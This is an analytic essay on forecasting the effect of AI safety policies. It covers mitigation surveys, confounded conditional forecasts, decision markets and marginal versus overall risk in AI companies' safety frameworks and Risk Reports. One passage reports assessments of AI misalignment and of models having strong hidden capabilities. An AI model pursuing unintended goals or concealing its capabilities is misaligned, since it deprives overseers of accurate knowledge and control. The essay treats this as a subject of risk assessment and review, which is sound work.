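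"Business as usual" is the clearer of the two descriptions and is close to an existing-measures baseline. But experts must still decide whether it includes a law that has passed but doesn't apply until 2027, or future safeguards from a company that routinely strengthens them with each new model. An expert who counted the next round of strengthening as an existing practice rather than an additional mitigation would give a lower risk for business as usual, which would leave less risk for additional mitigations to reduce.

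### Concrete packages and vague ones

The 2025 package is a concrete list, so anyone can compare the November screening policy with it part by part, see that most of the package is still missing, and ask experts a more precise question next time. Nobody can make this comparison with "pragmatic mitigations", a condition as hard to check afterwards as an undefined "substantial" slowdown.

Concrete policy packages have drawbacks. They go out of date as governments adopt parts of them, and they encourage false precision about policies that will never pass in that exact form. People also easily lose the details when summarising them, as happened with closed weights. The biorisk study could use a concrete package because it asked about one kind of disaster that depends on a few physical steps, such as ordering DNA, which a company can check, whereas power centralisation has no equivalent step.

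The concrete study covers much less but is more useful to a government deciding what to do. The Delphi study is better for choosing which risks to examine closely. Its business-as-usual estimates depend less on experts' imagination than its estimated reductions do, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of any particular law.

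An easy improvement would be to keep the short description and ask experts to tick the measures they had assumed. Analysts could then see whether experts who assumed stricter policies also gave lower risk estimates. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study of mitigations, which could supply the list of measures.

### Asking one person for both estimates

In both studies, the same people estimated the risk with and without safeguards. As in the COVID-19 hub, this keeps differences between forecasters from being mistaken for an effect of the policy. Suppose a pessimist estimates a 40% risk without safeguards and 20% with them, while an optimist estimates 2% and 1%. They agree that safeguards halve the risk. If researchers had asked the optimist only about the risk without safeguards and the pessimist only about the risk with them, safeguards would appear to raise the risk from 2%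 to 20%. Large random groups would make such a misleading result unlikely, but with estimates as spread out as those in the biorisk follow-up, the groups would have to be very large.

The drawback of asking experts both questions is that they can tell which answer should be lower. An expert who has just written 20% for business as usual is likely to write a smaller number for mitigations, even if she has no particular measure in mind, and may simply take off a third or a half. Saeri and colleagues report that the fall was statistically significant for all 24 risks, with uniformly large effects. Their test compares each expert's two answers, so it shows that experts consistently expected mitigations to help, but not whether they had good reasons. A habit of lowering the second answer would produce the same pattern.

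Researchers could check for this by showing some experts, chosen at random, only one scenario each. If the gap between the scenarios were much smaller among those experts, some of the original reduction would be due to asking the same people about both. The check would need far more than the 34 experts who rated the least familiar risk, so it would work only for the risks with the largest panels.

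In the biorisk follow-up, forecasters recorded how different laboratory results would change their estimate of the risk before the results were known. They gave a new estimate once the real result arrived, which can be compared with the change they had predicted. Estimates of how well safeguards work could be checked the same way. Experts could state today how much a specific screening law would lower the risk, and answer again after a legislature passes it. The second answer would still be an opinion, but a large gap between the two would be a reason for caution about relying on estimates for laws that have not passed.

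## Forecasts conditional on an AI policy and what they say about its effect

In the biorisk and Delphi studies, experts estimated the risk with and without safeguards, but the gap between the two estimates may not equal the benefit of the safeguards. A 2023 workshop drew policy advice from gaps of this kind. It was run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and AI experts tried to identify the policies that would most reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

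### The 2023 workshop

Aldred (2023) reports in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* that most of the workshop's questions were about either how likely a policy was if a warning event happened or how likely a dangerous development was if a policy was in force.

| Outcome | Condition | Median if it holds | Median otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for training AI, by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
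| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | API restrictions and export controls | 60% | 90% |

A "moderate catastrophe" was a disaster serious enough for a senior politician from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to publicly express concern. The self-improvement questions were about agents that rewrite their own "wrappers", the software that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps. The API restrictions would stop models from calling themselves through an API, the channel programs use to send requests to a model. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a model above a set level of capability.

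On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Aldred describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The summary gives no deadline for the self-improvement, which makes the 90% hard to interpret. Even so, it concludes, based on the fall from 90% to 67%, that raising the chance of API restrictions could be high-impact.

The workshop's other figures cast doubt on this. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and API restrictions together with export controls a 5% chance. So in five cases out of seven, the restrictions would arrive along with export controls, and the 67% is mostly a forecast about both policies. If x is the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then

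0.05 × 60% + 0.02 × x = 0.07 × 67%

which makes x about 85%. API restrictions alone would then go with a fall of only five percentage points, not 23. Medians from such small groups don't have to fit together, so the 85% is rough, but the example shows how easily a conditional forecast can credit one policy with the work of another.

Newer forecasting questions don't always mention policy. The nonprofit Foresight Institute has a separate project also called AI Pathways. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes two scenarios for 2035 and a set of Metaculus questions about milestones in them. These questions could show which scenario the world is following, but not what a law would change. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown, so they supply only one of the two forecasts needed for a comparison.

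### Two subtractions that look alike

Subtracting one conditional forecast from the other gives

P(harm | policy) − P(harm | no policy)

This compares the worlds that adopt the policy with the worlds that don't. The effect of the policy is the average, over all worlds, of

harm in a world with the policy − harm in the same world without it

Statisticians write the policy's average effect on the probability of harm as P(harm | do(policy)) − P(harm | do(no policy)). The "do" means someone imposes or withholds the policy regardless of circumstances.

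Suppose that the world in a few years is equally likely to be calm or alarming, and that governments usually act only when alarmed.

| | Calm world | Alarming world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments adopt the policy | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of harm without the policy | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of harm with the policy | 2% | 10% |

The policy halves the risk in both worlds. Governments adopt it half the time overall, and nine tenths of those cases are alarming worlds. An accurate forecaster therefore gives

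- harm if governments adopt the policy: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%
- harm if they don't: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

Imposing the policy everywhere would give an average risk of 6%, and banning it everywhere would give 12%. The worlds that adopt the policy would have had a risk of 18.4% without it, which is 12.8 points higher than the risk in the other worlds. The policy lowers their risk by 9.2 points, so it is still 3.6 points higher than in the others (9.2% compared with 5.6%). A reader who mistook this difference for the policy's effect would conclude that the policy raises the risk by nearly two thirds.

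The forecaster has made no mistake. An insurer that hears governments have adopted the policy should raise its estimate of the risk to 9.2%, because the adoption means that the world is probably alarming. The 9.2% is the wrong figure only when a minister uses it to decide whether to adopt the policy.

The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If calm worlds had careful governments that adopted the policy 90% of the time, and alarming worlds had reckless governments that adopted it only 10% of the time, the forecasts would be 2.8% with the policy and 18.4% without it. The policy would seem to cut the risk by 85%, when it actually halves it. A reader needs to know why governments adopt the policy to tell which way to correct a conditional forecast.

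The first row of the workshop's table shows that participants thought a catastrophe would triple the chance of limits on computing power. If alarm also makes API restrictions more likely, the 23-point gap could understate the restrictions' effect. The overlap with export controls biases the gap in the opposite direction, and we can't tell from the published medians which matters more.

### Asking a better question

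One remedy is to tell forecasters that a lottery will decide whether the policy takes effect, and ask for the risk under each result. In the example, a forecaster who understood the question would answer 6% and 12%. The biorisk and Delphi surveys asked experts to assume safeguards without saying how they came about, so some experts may have imagined safeguards imposed by lottery and others safeguards adopted by a government out of fear.

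Nobody can score the answers, because no lottery will take place. Forcing a policy on a government may also change how well the policy works. A regulator in a calm world might get a small budget and little cooperation, and a forecaster has to decide whether the imaginary lottery also provides more of both.

Forecasters can instead describe the world just before the decision and give a pair of forecasts for each description. Here they would say 4% and 2% for the calm world and 20% and 10% for the alarming one, so readers could see that the policy halves the risk in both. But real worlds differ in more than one way, and ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 descriptions, each needing two forecasts. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by a writer called Anders, was an early general statement of the whole problem, and a discussion of it addressed this "exponential explosion" in the number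 of forecasts. One commenter replied that the explosion is avoidable if each fact depends on only a few others, which may be true of some AI policies but would be hard to establish.

Forecasters also can't see some of the relevant facts. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of forecasting nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order itself would suggest that he was in a mood to take other risks, and a description of the battlefield before the order wouldn't include his mood.

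Deciding at random removes even hidden differences between the cases with and without the policy, provided that the forecast covers only the randomly decided cases. Suppose governments decide by coin toss 5% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Forecasts covering all cases are still 9.0% if they adopt the policy and 5.9% if they don't, so a little randomness barely helps. Forecasts that count only if the decision was made by coin toss give the correct figures, 6% with the policy and 12% without it. A regulator could plausibly randomize small decisions, such as which AI companies to inspect first, but a legislature seems much less likely to decide on a licensing law this way.

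### Hanson's case for decision markets

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that conditional forecasts should guide decisions and that betting markets are the way to get them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains that a price of 30 cents then suggests a 30% chance.

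*Conditional Markets*, the slides of a talk by Hanson, extends this to a decision about moving troops. One contract pays $1 if the government moves them, and another pays $1 if it moves them and there is a war. If the first costs 30 cents and the second costs 6 cents, the market's estimate of the chance of war given a troop movement is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay put, so an adviser can compare the two.

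Hanson calls the full version "futarchy". Voters and their representatives would decide what counts as a good outcome, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders in the markets expected to bring it about. The attraction is that anyone who knows something useful can profit by trading on it, even if officials would not have thought to ask them.

He has also proposed a smaller trial, described in notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014). It would use markets in the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. He guessed that these markets would cost about $1 million to set up. They would be a persuasive demonstration because the decision is clear and its results appear quickly. AI policy is a worse fit because a law can pass in a weakened form and the harm it is meant to prevent may be years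 away.

### Dynomight's coins

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) makes the fullest recent case against treating conditional market prices as estimates of causal effects. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation*, published three years earlier, compared conditional markets with observational studies. Suppose traders bet on Tesla's share price if the company's chair fires Elon Musk. They might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also suspect that a chair who fired Musk wanted to ruin him and would damage Tesla as well. The price conditional on firing him could then be low even though firing him would help.

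Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this, and uses two coins to show why. After trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B is worth more to a trader if traders may learn which way it lands before trading ends. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund, so the trader pays only if coin B turns out to be good.

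A user of the prediction market site Manifold actually set this up, and traders bid coin B up to 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Dynomight also proves that if a market always cancels bets below some price, no system of payouts can make everyone bid their true beliefs, because what traders believe about the cancelled cases never affects what they earn.

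Despite the title, Dynomight wants more conditional markets, and recommends treating their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically.

### How far the replies succeed

Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, agrees that making a decision requires knowing the outcome each option would cause, while markets estimate the outcome conditional on each option. He thinks the difference is rarely large enough to matter. His evidence is a set of diagrams that vary how an imaginary company's value with its present chief executive relates to its value without one. The diagrams show that the bias arises only in particular circumstances, but not how often those circumstances occur in real decisions.

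Hanson's more detailed defence, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, is that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone decides using that information. In the Manifold experiment, the organiser revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before trading closed, so the prices were badly biased before the reveal but led to the right choice at the end.

Dynomight had a second version for this. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that the organiser reveals coin B's nature. The price can now be wrong at the moment of decision. Assuming that traders are indifferent to risk and that coin B stays ahead until the truth comes out, its fair price U satisfies

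0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

so U is about 74 cents, well above coin A's 60. Choosing coin B costs only one percentage point in this case, but the same calculation gives 62 cents for a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads. The market would choose that coin too, and give up 15 points.

Coin B is overpriced even though it leads throughout, because later news can always cancel the bet. This is also a problem for one of the better comments on Dynomight's post, which argues that only options that look unlikely to win are overpriced, because a trader who bids an option into the lead can no longer count on a refund.

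Hanson accepts that the second version gives biased prices. He would avoid them by opening a new market just before each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. He would also announce when a decision is coming and let people with inside information trade. This seems a good solution for a company board that meets on a fixed date. It would be hard to do for AI policy, because the insiders would include laboratory staff and intelligence officials, and a government that suddenly adopts emergency rules has probably learned something that traders don't know.

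Hanson's least demanding suggestion is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A commenter asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the calm-and-alarming example suggests that it would. If the random rejections are pooled with the others, the forecast without the policy rises only from 5.6% to 6.2%. The forecast for random rejections alone is 18.4%, because those worlds are as alarming as the ones that adopt the policy. Comparing this with the 9.2% forecast under the policy correctly shows that the policy halves the risk in worlds where governments want it. The comparison doesn't show what the policy would do in worlds where governments don't want it, but that matters less to a government about to adopt it.

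The Manifold newsletter offers a looser defence, comparing Dynomight's coins to gerrymandering, a flaw that designers must guard against but that does not discredit elections. It also reports that a decision market beat one user 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, which is weak evidence for futarchy because random guessing would win such a contest half the time.

### Scoring a forecast whose condition never occurs

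If the United States never adopts API restrictions, nobody can score the 67% forecast. Markets usually void the bets in such cases and return the money. This is fair to traders, but it gives them little reason to think hard about unlikely policies.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 67% but carelessly writes 90% adds (0.90 − 0.67)², or about 0.053, to the expected score. If the question counts only when the policy passes, and the policy has a 7% chance of passing, that expected penalty falls to 0.0037, so a forecaster with limited time would do better to work on other questions.

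Traders face the same problem with money. The Manifold newsletter suggests that someone with a 4% savings account has little reason to correct a market that stands at 50% and should stand at 80% if there is an even chance that the bet is void. In that example, the bet still returns 30% on average, compared with about 22% from five years of saving. With a 7% chance that the bet counts, however, the average return falls to about 4% over the five years, far less than the savings account would earn.

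Voiding the market on the option not chosen can also reward dishonesty. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's real chance is 70% and the market is right about B. If the expert says so, the manager hires B, voids the market on A and pays the expert nothing. If the expert pretends B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and rewards the expert for improving the forecast for A. Someone with special knowledge of how a licensing law would work has a similar reason to make the alternatives look worse.

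Chen and colleagues' solution is a decision scoring rule, which adjusts scores for how likely the decision-maker was to choose each action. The simplest version divides the ordinary score by that probability. If an action has a 7% chance, its score counts about 14 times as much when the decision-maker chooses it. The expected score is 0.07 × (score ÷ 0.07), which equals the ordinary score, so forecasters gain nothing by neglecting unlikely actions or steering the decision.

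The division also removes the bias in the calm-and-alarming example. Out of 100 worlds, five calm ones and 45 alarming ones adopt the policy. Dividing by the chance of adoption counts each calm world ten times and each alarming world 1.11 times, so both groups have a weight of 50. The weighted risk is 6% with the policy, and the same method gives 12% without it. But this works only if someone knows the chance of adoption in each world. A decision-maker who randomises knows it, but nobody can say exactly how likely Congress was to pass a particular bill.

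Chen and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind gives everyone a strict incentive to be honest unless every action has some chance of being chosen. A government would therefore have to accept some chance of adopting the policy it likes least. In the example, a 5% chance of going without a good policy raises the average risk only from 6% to 6.3%. The political damage would be far greater, because ministers would have to defend a decision they had just been told was wrong one time in 20. Making the unwanted action less likely would make this rarer but increase the possible payments, since the score for an action with a 1% chance must be multiplied by 100.

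Wang and Pfeiffer turn the same idea into contracts that people can trade. If a policy has a 5% chance of being adopted, a contract pays $20 instead of $1 when the government adopts the policy and the predicted outcome happens. Traders pay in advance and get no refund if the government chooses something else, so they can't lose more than they paid. The average profit is the same as under the scoring rule, but most contracts would expire worthless, which could put off traders who dislike risk.

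Most decision-makers will refuse to randomise their choice of policy and will follow the best advice they get. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that it is a mistake for them to reward an expert for accuracy. Under one standard rule, an honest expert expects to score 1 point if the outcome is certain but only 0.25 if four outcomes are equally likely. The expert would therefore rather recommend a policy with a predictably bad result than a better one with an uncertain result.

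The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. A government could pay an adviser more the less harm AI causes, and let the adviser buy a larger stake at a rising price. An adviser who expects better results will buy more, so the size of the stake reveals the result the adviser expects from the recommended policy. But the government can't use such a rule to reward honest forecasts for the policies it rejects. It would learn the 6% forecast for the recommended policy but not the 12% forecast for the rejected one, so it would know which policy to choose but not how much difference that policy makes.

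Following Hanson's advice about timing also makes the forecasts harder to score. On the eve of a vote, forecasters know nearly everything the legislators know. In an alarming world, they would correctly forecast 10% with the policy and 20% without it, but the 20% forecast would have only a one-in-ten chance of being scored. A year earlier, each forecast would have had an even chance of being scored, but the forecasts would have been a misleading 9.2% with the policy and 5.6% without it. A forecasting site could ask the questions at both times and publish the probability of the policy beside each pair of forecasts. If that probability rose from 50% to 90%, readers would at least know that something had happened in between, and could ask whether it also changed the risk.

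## Overall and marginal risk in AI companies' safety reports

A company deciding whether to release an AI model compares a world with the model to a world without it, much as a government does when it assesses a policy. The result depends on what the company assumes about its rivals. If a competitor already sells a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability may add very little danger.

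Overall risk is the total level of risk, whoever causes it. Marginal risk is what one model or developer adds to the risk that would exist without it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy around this distinction in February 2026, and people are still arguing about the change.

### Five developers that each add nothing

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and any one of five developers could raise it to 2% by releasing its model. The models are equally useful to an attacker, who needs only one, so the risk stays at 2% even if the other four developers release theirs too.

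| Other developers that have released a model | Risk without this one | Risk with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| One | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Four | 2% | 2% | 0 |

Once all five models are out, each developer can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, because withdrawing its model would leave four others. The five marginal risks add up to zero, even though the developers have together doubled the risk. Dividing the increase equally would assign 0.2 points to each developer, but none could lower the risk by that amount on its own.

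The marginal risk estimate of zero is correct only if the rivals' models are equally dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that none of the other four models would help an attacker, the fifth adds 0.2 points in expectation. A developer that releases six months before the others also adds risk, about half a point that year, even if all five end up with equivalent models.

Some dangers don't overlap like this. Suppose instead that each of the five companies uses AI systems internally, and that each company's systems have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Without one of the companies it would be 3.9%, so each company's marginal risk is almost one percentage point. The argument that rivals are doing the same thing is therefore much stronger for attackers misusing public models than for AI systems going wrong inside a company.

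### What Anthropic changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company writes that it used to promise to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now argues that this could backfire, because if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

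The old promise was less absolute than that description suggests. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The policy therefore already made some allowance for marginal risk, but in a footnote that many readers missed.

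Since February the policy has had two lists of safety measures. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing filters against help with biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. For AI that could automate research, the industry list includes security that would probably have to withstand attacks by states. In the company list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and regular reports.

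Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors match the five-developer table well. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. In the example, an unsafe model adds a full point in the same two situations, when nobody else has released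 a model or everyone else has made theirs safe. If even one rival's model is unsafe, Anthropic promises no delay, only a serious effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

The standard of evidence makes these promises weaker than they look. Suppose Anthropic thinks it is 60% likely that all four rivals have made their models safe. An unsafe model of its own would then add 0.6 points in expectation, but a 60% likelihood is hardly "strong evidence", so the promise to match its rivals wouldn't apply. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

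### How the Risk Reports present each kind of risk

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, the company has to assess the "remaining absolute risk", which is the risk left after its own safeguards. This is similar to a country's with-measures projection because it counts the effect of those safeguards. It doesn't subtract the danger that rivals would pose anyway. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

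Anthropic must provide a full marginal analysis only if it has decided that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry and it is relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then compare its current and future models and safeguards with those of competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

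The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. It raised the company's rating for misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The assessment rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight mentions another company, so Anthropic could not lower its rating by pointing to a similar model from Google. That is appropriate because the danger mostly adds up across companies.

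In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's decision to cover both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given everyone else's models. Anthropic probably didn't have to include marginal risk, since it rated none of its own risks above "low". But it gives its ratings in words, without probabilities, so readers can't use them in a calculation like the five-developer one. "Low" could mean 2% a year to one reader and 0.01% to another.

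An assessment that counts safeguards can also be wrong about whether they were working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months. When Anthropic discovered this, it retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. If the company had also published the risk without filters, readers could have judged how much the lapse mattered.

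### What counts as already available

Claims about what a model adds need a cut-off date for the tools people already had. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that would let a well-funded team create new chemical or biological weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist it would "otherwise" need. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests reading "otherwise" as a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023.

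A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. Suppose ten models come out, and each raises the yearly risk by 0.1 points compared with the one before. A company that compares each model with its predecessor finds ten small increases, while one that always compares with 2023 finds that the total increase has reached one point by the tenth model.

The marginal analysis uses a different baseline, comparing Anthropic's models with what competitors have now or will have soon. The same model could therefore cross the weapons threshold and still have a marginal risk close to zero. A reader who saw only the marginal risk might think the model was harmless.

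Anthropic also had to choose a baseline for its threshold on automated AI research. One way to cross it is to double the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years' worth of progress in one. If AI training normally becomes nine times more effective each year, counting both computing power and better methods, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year. Anthropic compares the current pace both with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI and with the pace it would expect without that help. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that the company is close to the threshold.

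In July Anthropic ruled out a purely counterfactual version of this test, saying it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady but dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasons that AI's contribution might well be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, so that the trend continues instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means Anthropic could depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold in this way.

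### Redactions and outside reviews

The contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". The company can withhold material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. Since it revised its rules in July, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, but the fully unredacted report must now go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. Marginal-risk claims may be especially hard for outsiders to check, because comparisons with competitors are likely to involve unreleased models and other trade secrets.

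Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request one, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report. METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises the result by saying that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low.

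Reviews can catch errors that ordinary readers would miss. When METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, METR no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence, but it maintained its objection about partial automation. But a reviewer who sees only one company's report can't check what that company assumes about its rivals.

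### How other companies allow for their rivals

Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, according to Williams and Freund, and rules in California, New York and the European Union build on them. In early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each published a version of their framework that takes other developers into account in some way.

| Framework | What a model's added danger is measured against | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
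|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | No promise to follow the industry recommendations alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | May lower its safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No fixed date; asks if a model significantly helps an attacker | May follow its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones |
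| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | An equivalent rival model makes "uniquely" harder to meet |

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the other developer. In the five-developer example, the first condition doesn't constrain OpenAI, because once one unsafe model is available, the risk is 2% whatever OpenAI does. The last condition is more useful because it prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it would still allow OpenAI to be only slightly more careful than a reckless one.

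Meta's wording makes the result of its test depend partly on rivals' models. Suppose two companies develop equally dangerous models in the same month. Each could argue that its model doesn't uniquely enable anything, because the other one exists. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. It considers rivals only later, when it decides which safeguards to require.

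The frameworks also differ in how they treat results with and without safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave each model a risk score before and after mitigations. The 2025 version replaced these scores with separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind similarly tests for dangerous capabilities before judging whether its safeguards are adequate, while Meta bases release decisions on the risk that remains after mitigations. Separate results are more informative than a single verdict. Readers can see that a model would be more dangerous without its safeguards, but they can't calculate how much risk the safeguards remove, because a capability test doesn't give a probability of harm.

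### What one company's restraint would change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 at Anthropic and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in a personal capacity. He thinks it was never a good idea for responsible companies to slow down while others carry on. In the five-developer example, a company that withdraws its model gives up its revenue and some of its influence, and the risk remains 2%. Marginal risk is the right quantity for a company deciding on its own, as long as its decision doesn't affect what the others do.

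But if a pause had a 10% chance of persuading all four rivals to make their models safe, it would lower the expected risk by 0.1 points. Karnofsky thinks a pause is more likely to look like a false alarm, because there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince people that it is high. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He accepts that pausing to raise the alarm could someday be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

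He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments. If the company had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it didn't. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements. This seems to be one of his better arguments, because a company can report a high risk more honestly if doing so doesn't automatically halt its business. The argument also doesn't depend on whether rivals would follow a pause.

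The grey zone is also a problem for the new policy, which requires Anthropic to publish a full marginal analysis only after the company decides that risk across the industry is high. If Karnofsky is right that the evidence could stay ambiguous for a long time, Anthropic might never decide this, and the extra duties would never apply. Meanwhile, concern about what competitors would do could still shape its decisions.

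### When every company can cite the others

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. No one of the five developers can avoid the risks from the other four models, but all five developers could avoid them by acting together. If each developer will make its model safe only when the others have, all five models could stay unsafe indefinitely, and each developer could still defend its own choice. A government that can regulate all five should therefore consider the full percentage point.

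Karnofsky rejects the idea that this is mainly a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies wouldn't cooperate. If one of the five refuses to make its model safe, the other four can't reduce the risk in the example at all. But this is only true if the fifth company's model is just as capable. If it is a year behind, the other four could keep the risk at 1% for that year, and governments could use the time to write rules that bind the fifth.

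Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective problem is real and that honesty is better than a promise it wouldn't keep, but they worry that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent in return. They argue that Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. They would also like it to make more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

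Other critics are harsher. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, lists version 3 among his reasons for doubting Anthropic, because it abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in October with a list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters and a delay to the Mythos model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, more than 1,000 people have signed a November statement led by the center that accuses the company of having "watered down its safety commitments". Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts costs without waiting for its rivals, but they don't replace a commitment, because outsiders can't know whether the company will make the same choice next time.

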